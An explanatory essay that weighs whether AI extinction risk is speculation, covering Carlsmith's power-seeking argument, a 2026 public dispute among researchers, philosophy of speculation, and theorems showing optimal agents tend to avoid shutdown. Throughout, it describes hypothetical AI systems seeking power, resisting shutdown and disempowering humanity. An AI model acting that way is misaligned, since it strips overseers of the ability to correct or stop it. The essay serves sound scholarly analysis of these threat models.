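# Is AI extinction risk speculation? Theory, evidence and the dispute over how to treat it

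## The extinction argument and the charges against it

AI extinction risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence kills every human being. One idea behind it dates from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good described machines that would design better machines and far surpass human intelligence. The extinction claim reached a wide public in May 2023, when hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Policymakers are inclined to dismiss such concerns as "overblown and speculative", according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025). Defenders answer that the claim is the conclusion of an argument, and that anyone who rejects it should say which premise fails. Whether that demand is fair depends on the premises, which are a mix of forecasts about technology, a thesis about how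 goals lead to behaviour, and a value judgement.

### The terms

Extinction is narrower than existential catastrophe, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Existential risk is the chance of extinction or any other permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. If people survived indefinitely under the control of machines, with no say over their own future, that could be an existential catastrophe even if the machines killed no one.

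The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gives usable definitions of the other terms in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a long report written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He counts behaviour as misaligned when the designers did not intend it and it comes from a problem with the system's objectives. A trading program that tries to make its owner money but loses it on a bad forecast is not misaligned, because its objective was fine. Carlsmith says misalignment is more like an employee stealing from the company than giving a poor presentation. News reports use the word more loosely. *How AI could put humanity at risk*, an Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times, explains misalignment as AI models acting without human authorisation, coordinating with other models or evading oversight. A misaligned system might do those things, but a system might also do some of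 them for other reasons.

Most misalignment would not threaten the species. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends power to only one of two towns during storms. People in the other town may suffer badly, but the damage is limited and someone can fix it, because the system does not try to get more computers or to stop engineers from taking it off the grid. The damage would have no such limit if the system sought power, meaning that it acquired and kept resources, options or influence as a means to its other objectives.

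The usual explanation for why a system would do that unasked is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. An agent whose goal is to make paper clips and one whose goal is to prove theorems both do better if nobody switches them off, and both can use more money and computing power. Carlsmith, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, lists several such means: self-preservation, protecting one's goals from change, better cognition, better technology and more resources. He applies the thesis to systems that plan strategically in pursuit of flawed objectives, and he expects them to seek power "in general and by default", which leaves room for exceptions. He insists that this is an empirical claim. A system could plan skilfully for a bad goal and never consider plans that involve seizing power, and training might turn out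 to produce such systems.

### Seven premises

Carlsmith's argument has six premises and covers the period up to 2070. The seventh premise below is not his, but the claim about extinction depends on it.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans, and understand what power would do for those plans.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
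3. It is much harder to build versions that will not seek power in unintended ways than to build versions that will, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways and with high impact, say more than $1 trillion of damage between them.
5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.
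7. Disempowerment ends in the death of every human.

Carlsmith requires the systems in premise 1 to outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. They need not be superintelligent or match humans at everything. They must also choose their actions by consulting a model of the world that can predict, about as accurately as a person could, what would happen if they resisted a shutdown. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, plans in this way, but its model covers only the game.

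"Incentives" in premise 2 covers more than what buyers want. If people pay well for tables and the only cheap wood is flammable, there are incentives to build flammable tables, though nobody wants a fire. Similarly, a company might want only a good automated engineer but find that the most efficient way to train one produces a strategic planner. Carlsmith's main doubt about this premise is that combining planning with strategic awareness may prove less useful than it looks. Collections of specialised systems might do most of the work without any of them having strategic awareness.

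Premise 3 is that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that seem good enough. It doesn't rule out building safe systems. The standard of safety is fairly modest, because a system meets it if it never seeks power in unintended ways on the inputs it actually receives after deployment, whatever it might have done on others.

The jump in scale from premise 4 to premise 5 is large. After a trillion dollars of damage, people could still recall products, pass laws and agree on bans, and Carlsmith finds it plausible that they would contain a series of worsening failures by these means. Premise 5 requires all such correction to fail permanently. It would hold even if many AI systems competed and bargained with one another and none dominated, as long as humans had no power left among them.

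Premise 6 is mostly about value. Someone who expects the machines to create a very good future after taking power, perhaps because they would be conscious and happy, might deny that humanity's loss of power was a catastrophe. Carlsmith does not share this optimism, but he treats the moral question as complicated.

His report does not argue for premise 7. He names extinction as one way in which AI systems could disempower humanity, but notes that they might equally gain power mainly by peaceful means, such as selling goods and services that people want. He compares disempowered humans to chimpanzees, which still exist although their prospects now depend largely on what humans do. So someone could accept premises 1 to 6 and still think that nobody will die. The extinction claim also does not depend on premise 6, since it goes directly from disempowerment to death, so disputing only the value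 judgement in that premise does not weaken the extinction claim.

Each premise assumes the ones before it, so the chance that all of them hold is the chance of premise 1, times the chance of premise 2 given premise 1, and so on. Carlsmith multiplied these probabilities to reach an estimate of about 5% for existential catastrophe by 2070, which he later raised to more than 10%. Serious doubt about any premise lowers the total, but only for this route to catastrophe. Refuting a premise would therefore defeat the argument without showing that its conclusion is false. Carlsmith points out that systems less sophisticated than those he describes might also seek power, and that a laboratory might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity even if the commercial incentives were weak.

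### The dispute of September 2026

The resignation of Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the claim in the news on 8 September 2026. He had spent about three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast quantities of data. He wrote on X that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. This was his own estimate, but a summary printed above the news agency story in The Korea Times, *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), attributed it to Anthropic.

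Others in the field backed the two men. Samuel Marks, also of Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees at AI developers are generally more worried (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*). Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, went further than Hubinger. He told CNN, in a story that Scripps News carried, that he meant "literally everyone on the planet dying" and thought it the most likely outcome.

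Coxon and Hubinger were both talking about future AI, not the models of September 2026. Coxon told CNN that there was no risk of extinction "right now", because current models are not intelligent enough to outsmart people to that degree, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes Hubinger as saying that he considers the risk from present models low but fears a superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. This is a bolder claim than Carlsmith's, because the date is much nearer, the machines are more capable, and the result is death. Someone who thinks 2030 is absurdly early, or who doubts that self-improvement will run away, disagrees with Coxon but may still accept premises 1 to 6.

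A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a doom loop. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told the Associated Press that the arguments were unsound and called them "sci-fi". Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that within about a week, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had condemned predictions of armageddon as irresponsible and China had spoken of "fearmongering", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed.

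The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, gave a more useful reply than most in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). He accepts Coxon as a witness to what people inside the companies think, but sees much less reason to trust their judgement on matters outside their technical expertise, such as how wars work. This seems right as far as it goes. Coxon's post and Hubinger's reply are good evidence that some of the people who build these systems are sincerely afraid, but their sincerity does not settle whether any of the seven premises is true.

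### Five charges

The words "speculation", "sci-fi" and "handwaving" cover at least five different charges, and people slide from one to another within a few lines. *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation*, an article in the newsletter Big Technology, begins by calling the risk "completely unquantifiable" and within a few sentences calls the predictions science fiction, as though a claim without a number were also a claim without evidence. In the CNN story, a complaint that the details are sparse is followed directly by a remark from Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, that scientific claims require falsifiability. But a prediction can be short on detail and still be testable. Each of the five charges needs a different answer, and a good answer to one may not address the others.

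The simplest charge is that there is no known evidence. This is what Big Technology means when it calls the fears "just speculation for now", though the same article warns against discounting them completely. Answering the charge requires observations, either of what AI systems have done or of comparable cases, that make a premise more probable. Because the argument has seven premises, the charge could easily hold against some and fail against others.

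Critics also object that the argument is only a model. They say its agents are more idealised than any real software, so what follows for an imaginary paper-clip maximiser may not follow for a product that a company has trained, tested and patched. Carlsmith takes this worry seriously. He avoids treating AI systems as maximisers of a mathematical utility function, and he names the reasoning about planning and power-seeking as one of the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead. Evidence of alarming incidents would not fully answer the objection. A full answer requires working through the derivation to identify exactly which assumptions the conclusion needs and how closely real systems must fit them for the conclusion to apply.

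Khlaaf's remark belongs to the charge that nobody can test the claim. This charge is more serious than a lack of evidence, and a defender cannot answer it with more supporting examples. The defender has to name findings that would count against a premise, preferably before anyone looks for them. Lacking evidence does not make a claim untestable, since even a testable claim has no evidence behind it before its first test.

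Another charge concerns the probabilities given for extinction. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* asks where on earth they come from, and complains that researchers put figures on things for which they have no framework. Hubinger's 10% is an obvious target. A person might think every premise possible, and several of them well supported, and still hold that no overall figure deserves trust. To answer the charge, a defender would have to explain what such a figure could rest on, or why a government or a company can reasonably act without one.

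Marcus objects that the argument lacks a concrete scenario. Even if machines were superintelligent and wanted to take over, he writes, someone would still have to explain how that leads to the annihilation of the whole species, and he has never seen this done with any sophistication. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, told CNN that "handwaving" is fine in casual conversation but that legislation needs a chain of physical evidence. The other side partly concedes the point. Coxon admitted that specific scenarios are very difficult to convey, and Carlsmith calls his own survey of the ways an AI system might gain power speculative and even "science-fiction-y", and offers its items only as illustrations. Soares thinks the details hardly matter, because a self-improving AI would find methods that no human can foresee.

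The missing scenario is a problem for premises 5 and 7, which require power-seeking to overwhelm humanity and then everyone to die. It has little bearing on whether companies will build such systems or how hard they are to align. To meet the charge, defenders need either a scenario whose steps hold up under scrutiny from experts on viruses, weapons and supply chains, or a good reason why the lack of one should not count against the claim.

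## What makes a claim speculative

People who call the extinction claim speculative usually mean that it lacks evidence. Philosophers of science have written little about the word, and the three main accounts of it disagree about whether a speculation has to lack evidence, so the same premise can be a speculation on one account and not on another. Three premises are good test cases because people know much more about some of them than others: premise 2 (there are strong incentives to build the systems), premise 3 (safe versions are much harder to build) and premise 7 (disempowerment ends in everyone's death).

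### Popper's bold hypotheses

The philosopher Karl Popper wanted scientists to put forward bold hypotheses. In *Science & Speculation*, the philosopher Adrian Currie (2021) reads this as an account of speculation with two parts. A bold hypothesis has many possible falsifiers, meaning observations that would clash with its predictions, and it departs from what people currently accept. The claim that all heavenly bodies obey an inverse-square law has more possible falsifiers than the same claim about our solar system, because a star anywhere could violate it. Proposing an entirely new dynamics is bolder than saying that a few bodies break the law, because it departs further from accepted belief.

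Popper considered boldness a virtue, so his account is awkward for critics of the extinction claim. A critic who calls the claim both speculative and untestable cannot mean "speculative" in Popper's sense of bold, because a claim that nothing could refute is not bold.

Premise 2 is hardly bold. Nobody is surprised that capable AI can make money, although Carlsmith's doubt about whether planning and strategic awareness are worth combining makes the premise less obvious than it sounds. The word "strong" is also so vague that few observations would clearly refute the premise. Premise 3 is bolder, because a cheap training method that reliably produced safe systems would count against it, and any new method might turn out to be one. It is bolder still if it covers every possible way to build advanced AI, not only today's methods. It probably departs less from the beliefs of an alignment researcher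 than from those of an engineer who expects products to get safer with each version.

Premise 7 departs furthest from what most people believe, so it is very bold in one of Popper's two respects. It is not obviously bold in the other, because the observation that would most directly refute it is people surviving for generations after machines took power, and nobody could observe that until the disaster had already begun.

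### Achinstein's missing evidence

Peter Achinstein's *Speculation* (2019) gives a definition much closer to what the critics mean. A hypothesis is a speculation for a person if that person does not know there is evidence for it. The person must also think the hypothesis is true, close to the truth or at least a candidate worth considering, and must introduce it while explaining, predicting, unifying or calculating something. These conditions exclude someone who assumes a claim only to derive a contradiction from it.

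A claim can be speculation even if evidence for it exists, as long as the person making it does not know of that evidence. People can also speculate without noticing, because they never state the assumption. This easily happens with premise 7, when someone goes from "the machines take over" to "everyone dies" as though they were a single event.

Speculation in this sense differs from idealisation. A population geneticist may assume that a population is infinite because this makes the model easier to handle, while knowing that no population is, so it would be pointless to ask for evidence. Achinstein calls these assumptions speculations too, though "truth-irrelevant" ones. His main example is the imaginary incompressible fluid that the physicist James Clerk Maxwell used in 1855 to represent electric and magnetic fields. Haufe (2019), in a review of *Speculation*, objects that Maxwell was no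 more speculating about his fluid than Shakespeare was when he gave Hamlet a noble birth. He argues that the idea of lacking evidence does not apply to invented things, and that Achinstein uses "speculation" so broadly that almost anything qualifies.

Haufe seems right about the fluid, and Currie reserves "speculation" for hypotheses that someone thinks could be true. The dispute about AI needs this narrower usage. The perfectly rational agent in a mathematical proof about power-seeking is an idealisation, and the question is whether the result still holds for imperfectly rational systems. Premises 2, 3 and 7 are claims about the actual world, so it is fair to ask for evidence for each.

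Under Achinstein's definition, whether a claim is speculation depends on who makes it, so two people can make the same claim when only one of them is speculating. An executive who has seen what customers will pay for AI agents knows of evidence for premise 2, unlike a columnist who just assumes that companies want such systems. A researcher who has watched training produce an objective that nobody intended has some evidence for premise 3, which someone who only read the premise in a headline may lack. It is hard to name anyone with comparable evidence for premise 7.

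Schindler, in another review of *Speculation*, thinks that whether a claim is speculation should not depend on what a particular person knows. He says that someone unaware of the evidence for man-made climate change is ignorant, and that Achinstein cannot distinguish ignorance from speculation. Schindler's view is the better one for a public dispute, where what matters is whether anyone has evidence and can show it. Premise 3 therefore does not become speculation when a critic chooses not to read the research, and an insider's hints about things known only inside the company do not stop premise 7 from being speculation.

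A good deal also depends on what counts as evidence. On the usual Bayesian definition, an observation *e* is evidence for a hypothesis *h* if it makes *h* more probable:

P(*h* | *e*) > P(*h*)

Achinstein finds this too weak. He requires that, given the observation *e*, the probability of an explanatory connection between the hypothesis *h* and *e* is more than ½. There is such a connection if *h* explains *e*, *e* explains *h*, or something else explains both. In effect, the observation has to make the hypothesis more likely than not.

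Suppose an experiment raises the probability of premise 3 from 20% to 35%. Someone who knows the result is no longer speculating about premise 3 by the Bayesian standard, but still is by Achinstein's. The choice of threshold is arbitrary, as Schindler says, but the difference between the two standards probably explains part of the dispute. Defenders who say there is evidence mean that something has raised the claim's probability, while critics who say there is none mean that nothing has made the claim likely, so both can be right about the same experiment.

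Premise 2 probably passes both tests. Premise 7 may narrowly pass the Bayesian one, since humans have wiped out many species that could not resist, but that record does not by itself make the premise more likely than not. The conclusion has the same problem. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% would be speculating, in Achinstein's stricter sense, if they said it will happen. But they usually say there is a serious chance of it, which is a different claim and needs different support.

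### Currie's productive hypotheses

Currie thinks Popper, Achinstein and his own earlier account all start in the wrong place. In that account, he imagined a cautious reasoner who believes a hypothesis only as far as the evidence demands. A hypothesis was speculative to the extent that scientists' interest in pursuing it exceeded that reasoner's confidence in it. He then separated productive from idle speculation. Currie and Sterelny (2017), in *In defence of story-telling*, argue that a speculative story about the distant past can serve as a scaffold, because new evidence becomes relevant once someone has told the story. Speculation is idle when it gives inquiry no direction, for instance when nobody uses it to set up rival scenarios and look for evidence that would favour one of them.

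Premise 3 does well on this test because it suggests experiments on how training shapes a system's objectives. Premise 7 could also do well if a defender described several paths from disempowerment, including one in which people survive much as chimpanzees do now, and asked what would make one path more likely than another. Soares replies that a self-improving AI would find methods no human can foresee. That may be true, but it doesn't suggest any further research.

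Currie has since stopped defining speculation by missing evidence, for three reasons. First, such definitions treat the link between hypothesis and evidence as something one can inspect on its own, when in practice it depends on a great deal of background knowledge. A palaeontologist can infer an extinct animal from a fossil because of what palaeontologists know about how fossils form, not because of an abstract rule of inference. Second, nearly every scientific result goes somewhat beyond its evidence, so these definitions make nearly every result speculative to some degree, which gives policymakers little guidance. Third, the definitions do not explain why scientists sometimes call their own work speculative without embarrassment. Currie admits that these objections are not decisive, because an opponent can define speculation by evidence and discuss its uses separately.

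His newer account defines speculation by its function. A hypothesis is speculative if it is justified by what it makes possible for inquiry. It may open a new area of research, support the development of an experiment or theory, show that something is possible at all, or link separate bodies of knowledge. Evidence matters for only some of these functions, and even a hypothesis with excellent evidence can be speculative. A hypothesis with no evidence is a badly supported assertion rather than a speculation if its proponent offers it simply as a fact.

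The account helps distinguish two uses of the word. Scientists apply it to their own work to tell readers what to judge it by. Geologists studying the islands of the central Philippines, for example, labelled their account of the islands' origin a speculation and named the magnetic survey that would show whether it was feasible. The derogatory use usually concerns someone else's work. Achinstein's example is Henry Brougham, who in 1803 dismissed Thomas Young's wave theory of light as "a work of fancy, useless in science". Brougham had not refuted the theory, and it later became standard physics. String theory, which has attracted the same charge, still has no experimental confirmation. The label did not settle whether either theory was true. Achinstein rejects the rule that scientists should never speculate.

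Currie finds three complaints behind the derogatory use of "speculative": the hypothesis fails scientific standards, it is dangerous if the public takes it seriously, or it only reinforces what people already believe. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, makes versions of all three about AI. He calls many of the claims unfounded, says they have harmful practical consequences, and traces their appeal to science fiction. But he defines speculation as "conceptualizing beyond the factual", which is broad enough to include an ordinary budget forecast. Calling a claim speculative in this sense shows very little, so his case has to rest on the three complaints.

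Currie accepts the complaint about standards when someone has presented a hypothesis as well supported, but its real merit is that it might lead to useful research. This seems the fairest case against premise 7. The premise needs little evidence as a prompt for research, and Currie (2024), in *Existential Risk, Creativity and Well-Adapted Science*, argues that the study of existential risk should favour creativity, partly because it deals with unprecedented events. But Coxon was warning the public about the end of the decade, not proposing a research programme, and on Currie's account people should judge such a warning by its evidence.

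Premise 3 has both roles, since a laboratory can design experiments around it and a campaigner can assert it as fact. Premise 2 is mostly a plain assertion, but an economist might use it to link research on AI markets with research on accidents. Currie would then call it a speculation, however good its evidence was. This doesn't help defenders much, because showing that a premise is fruitful doesn't answer a critic who says it has no evidence.

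### What one weak premise does

The conclusion of a valid argument can still be speculative, although defenders often reply that the extinction claim cannot be mere speculation because it is the conclusion of an argument. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, so anyone can build one from premises for which there is no evidence. Even good evidence for every premise may not be enough. The extinction claim rests on every premise except premise 6. If each of those six is 90% likely given the ones before it, the conclusion is 53% likely (0.9⁶). At 85% each, it is 38% likely, and the conclusion would fail Achinstein's stricter test even though every premise would pass it comfortably.

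The Bayesian standard is easier for the defender to meet. Evidence for one premise is also evidence for the conclusion, provided that it doesn't change the probabilities of the other premises. Suppose the probabilities of the other five multiply to 5%, and new findings raise premise 3 from 40% to 80%. The chance of extinction by this route doubles, from 2% to 4%. There would then be some evidence for the claim, but not enough to believe it. But evidence for one premise can also count against another. An alarming incident might make premise 3 more likely and premise 5 less likely, by frightening governments into action.

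Suppose that premises 1 to 5 have a 30% chance of all being true and that nobody has any evidence about premise 7. The chance of extinction by this route then lies somewhere between zero and 30%, and there is very little basis for choosing a figure in that range. Better evidence for premise 2 might raise the upper limit, but it would not help anyone choose a figure below it. A defender of the argument can use the evidence to argue for disempowerment, but should present extinction as speculation. The lack of evidence for premise 7 does not give a critic reason to call premise 2 or 3 speculative.

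It is easy to forget that arguments like this one are conditional. Nordmann, a critic of speculative ethics, describes a "radical foreshortening of the conditional", in which people start to base decisions on a merely possible future as though it were already on its way. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) cite him in *AI going rogue?*, a review assessing how much of the academic literature on AI and existential risk is open to this kind of criticism.

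### A review of 81 papers

The three reviewers searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of academic research, on 27 September 2024. They found 233 records, removed 45 duplicates and checked the abstracts of the other 188. That left 110 papers to read, and they dropped 29 of these for not fitting their criteria. At least two reviewers read each paper. They wanted to know how the papers define AI and connect it with existential risk, how they handle time and probability, and which material, institutional and economic conditions they discuss.

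Many of the reviewed papers define AI by comparing it with humans, often through games and benchmarks. A considerable share bring in consciousness, sentience or autonomy, and tend to assume that machines will acquire them. Artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that equals or surpasses humans, remains so poorly defined that the reviewers call it more a mindset than a theory. Dates and probabilities are common. One paper argues that AI will have permanently disempowered humanity by 2100 at the latest, and another estimates a 5% chance that general intelligence will arrive within a few years. The reviewers think such figures make the papers seem precise and objective.

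Bareis and colleagues were most struck that almost none of the papers discusses the chips, server farms, investment and politics on which any advanced AI would depend. Thorstad is an exception, arguing that the hypothesis of runaway self-improvement does not account for resource limits and diminishing research productivity. Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are closer to speculative "wishful worries" than to plausible developments that policymakers must treat as a priority.

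The criticism about sentience mostly doesn't apply to the seven premises, because none of them requires an AI system to be conscious. The criticism about material conditions is more serious, because anyone who asserts premise 1 or 2 should be able to say where the computing power and the money will come from.

The review has weaknesses. Bareis and colleagues report their findings in words such as "many" and "almost no", so a reader cannot tell whether 20 or 60 of the 81 papers appeal to sentience. They included only articles from the two databases, although they cite an earlier review which observed that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. They acknowledge that their search missed some scientific views. They also state in their methods section that these futures "can neither be proven or disproven". This is an assumption they brought to the papers, so it would be wrong to cite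 it as a finding of the review.

They think speculation stimulates the imagination and can open up new ways of thinking, but that it should start from strong premises about the world as it is, such as the struggle over chips or the concentration of AI infrastructure in a few hands. Premise 2 can start from such facts today, while Premise 7 would need comparable facts about, for example, how power stations would keep running without people to run them.

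## What the mathematical models prove

A mathematical model can show, without any data, that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions hold in the real world. A proof can still settle part of a dispute when people disagree about whether an argument works at all. They disagree in this way about instrumental convergence, the thesis that different goals lead to similar means. Carlsmith relies on this thesis for premise 3 (safe versions are much harder to build) and premise 4 (some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways). Some AI researchers, including Yann LeCun, have suspected that the idea comes from imagining machines as people.

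Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, wrote in his *Review of debate on instrumental convergence* that both sides should instead be debating how likely it is that seeking power is optimal, given an environment and some beliefs about the agent's objective. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) answered that question for a class of simple environments in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, and most later theorems on the subject build on their work.

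### One way to stop, three ways to go on

Their setting is a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. The model has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state when the agent acts. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and it is optimal if no other policy collects more total reward. Later rewards count for less in this total, with a reward *t* steps away counting for γᵗ of its face value, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. An agent with γ close to 1 is very patient, and one with γ at 0 cares only about the next step.

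In a world smaller than the one in the paper's illustration, an agent can either shut down, which puts it in the state Off for good, or enter a corridor. From the corridor it can walk into room A, B or C, where it stays for good. Nobody knows the agent's reward function, so suppose that each state's reward is set independently at random, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. Suppose also that the agent is so patient that one step in the corridor counts for almost nothing. It will head for whichever of the four end states has the highest reward. Each is equally likely to be that state, so shutting down is optimal with probability 1/4 and entering the corridor is optimal with probability 3/4.

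The agent usually goes on because three of the four places where it might want to end up are beyond the corridor. The calculation does not include a fear of death. With nine rooms instead of three, the probability of going on would be 9/10.

The result requires an agent that cares about later steps and can choose its room. An agent that cared only about the next step would compare Off with the corridor, and would be equally likely to prefer either. The odds would also be even if the agent landed in a room by chance, because it would be comparing one random number with the average of three others.

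Turner and colleagues define power in terms of this control. The power of a state is roughly how much reward an agent could expect to collect from there if it acted optimally, averaged over the reward functions it might have:

power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*(*s*) is the total the best policy collects starting from state *s*, *R*(*s*) is the reward of *s*, and E is the average over reward functions. The definition subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent doesn't control where it starts, and the fraction stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Off has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number between 0 and 1. The corridor has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three such numbers. One action seeks more power than another if it leads, on average, to states with more power, so going on is power-seeking here.

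### The symmetry argument

The theorem doesn't require rewards to be independent random numbers, which a real agent's rewards are unlikely to be. An agent whose reward function gives 9 to Off, 4 to A, 2 to B and 1 to C shuts down. Swapping the rewards of Off and A makes it go on instead. The same swap turns every reward function that makes shutting down strictly best into one that favours going on, and no two turn into the same one, because repeating the swap restores the original. So among the 24 ways to assign four given numbers to the four end states, those that favour shutting down cannot outnumber those that favour going on.

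This one swap shows that at least half of the arrangements favour going on. Swaps with B and C give each arrangement that favours shutdown further partners that favour going on. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, raised the figure to at least three-quarters for the small world that illustrates the original paper, which also has one shutdown state and three other states where the agent can stay for good. A direct count in the four-state world gives the same share, 18 of 24 arrangements. Turner and Tadepalli add that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one in a million reward functions would make dying immediately the best choice.

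The general theorem applies to agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. Suppose two choices lead to separate sets of lasting outcomes, and relabelling the states would turn the smaller set into part of the larger one. Then, for any reward function, at least as many ways of rearranging its rewards among the states favour the larger set as favour the smaller. In Pac-Man, stepping into a ghost leads only to a "game over" state, while other directions lead to thousands of lasting outcomes. Most ways of rewarding the game's states therefore favour staying alive, even though most look nothing like its usual score.

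The theorem applies to more than survival. In the four-state world, 18 of the 24 arrangements also make it best to avoid room A. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that tends not to stay forever on one particular spot in a room, though it may well cross that spot. Shutdown is different because the agent cannot leave it, so an agent that doesn't want to end up there must never enter. Keeping options open can also be welcome. By similar reasoning, a robot crossing a room tends not to break a vase straight away, because breaking it would leave the robot with fewer options.

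Turner and colleagues also conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They say they don't yet formally understand if, when or why power-seeking policies disempower others, and they describe an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions. So the theorem may support premises 3 and 4, but it doesn't show that power-seeking would overwhelm humanity (premise 5) or that everyone would then die (premise 7).

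### Three assumptions

The result in the four-state world depends little on the assumption that agents are optimal, which is a weak one because even superhuman systems rarely are. An agent that picked one of the four end states at random would still go on three times out of four. The result does depend on no end state having an advantage, and mistakes that fall evenly on all four do not create one. Turner and colleagues expected their main conclusions to hold for imperfect agents too, and a chapter of Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies.

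The assumption that an agent pursues the rewards attached to states is harder to defend. Turner himself later called it a serious error to base his work on optimal policies for a reward function. He argues that in current reinforcement learning, the reward mainly controls how strongly each piece of experience changes the network. The trained network won't necessarily aim at reward, so a theorem about optimal policies may not describe any network that training produces. Turner, who describes himself as "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments", has said that he misdirected thousands of hours to proving power-seeking theorems.

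He still thinks the theorems are interesting when applied to a system that plans with an internal goal of its own. That condition narrows their use, but perhaps less than it seems, because Premise 1 is also about systems that plan. The theorems could still apply to the systems that worry Carlsmith, if training produces any.

The most damaging assumption is that goals are spread evenly. The symmetry argument relies on counting arrangements, and a count gives a probability only if the arrangements are equally likely. Suppose developers train their systems to accept shutdown and succeed with 90% of them, so that Off has the highest reward in those systems. Going on is then optimal for only 10% of systems, although it is still optimal in 18 of the 24 arrangements and the theorem is still true. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but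 reply that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. That may be right, but it is close to premise 3 itself, so an argument from the theorem to premise 3 can't assume it.

### Random desires

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, accepts random goals for the sake of argument and still finds much less convergence than Bostrom claimed. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are completely unknown. Her desires assign a number to every way the whole world could be, and she chooses the act with the highest expected value. Gallow picks the desires at random and asks whether some acts are more likely than others to be best. He says Sia has a bias towards one of *n* acts if she chooses it with probability above 1/*n*, which is a low standard because that probability may still be small. He thinks it fair to doubt that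 random desires are realistic, since training a system for a task might make it more likely to want to do that task.

Gallow finds that Sia is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve her present desires, and acts that give her more choices later. The bias against chance arises because a gamble's value is an average over several outcomes, so it is less likely to be the best or worst of many options. The bias towards preserving desires is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow finds no general bias towards the rest of Bostrom's list, which is survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology and acquiring resources.

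The bias towards more choices fits the theorem of Turner and colleagues. In the four-state world, going on means both surviving and having more choices, but in other decisions an option can offer one without the other. If Sia's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would delay the delivery. Gallow also points out that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take.

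In the four-state world, going on has no drawbacks for the agent. If it took effort that lowered the reward of each room by 0.25, the probability that going on is optimal would fall from 75% to about 50%. Some people reply that a superintelligence would find power easy to acquire. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the drawbacks are small is assuming something about desires that were supposed to be unknown.

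This is a good answer to an argument from rationality alone, but not to one based on what companies will build. A system that runs large projects for months would have more use for money and computing power than one that fetches milk, and whether companies will build such systems is an empirical question. Gallow concludes that the biases at best weakly support Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome, and that understanding the dangers requires less speculation and more empirical work.

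### How much power an agent would want

Even if AI systems seek power, they may not seek enough of it to disempower humanity. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accuses defenders of the argument for catastrophe of conflating three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He thinks the argument needs the last claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states, which can seek power without destroying all their competitors.

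Thorstad objects that the theorem about shutdown supports only the claim that a system will probably resist being switched off if it already has goals whose achievement would disempower humanity. This helps to defend premise 5 against the suggestion that people could simply turn it off, but it doesn't show that systems will have such goals. An agent that wants to save the whales also has a reason to stay on, and that need not make anyone worse off.

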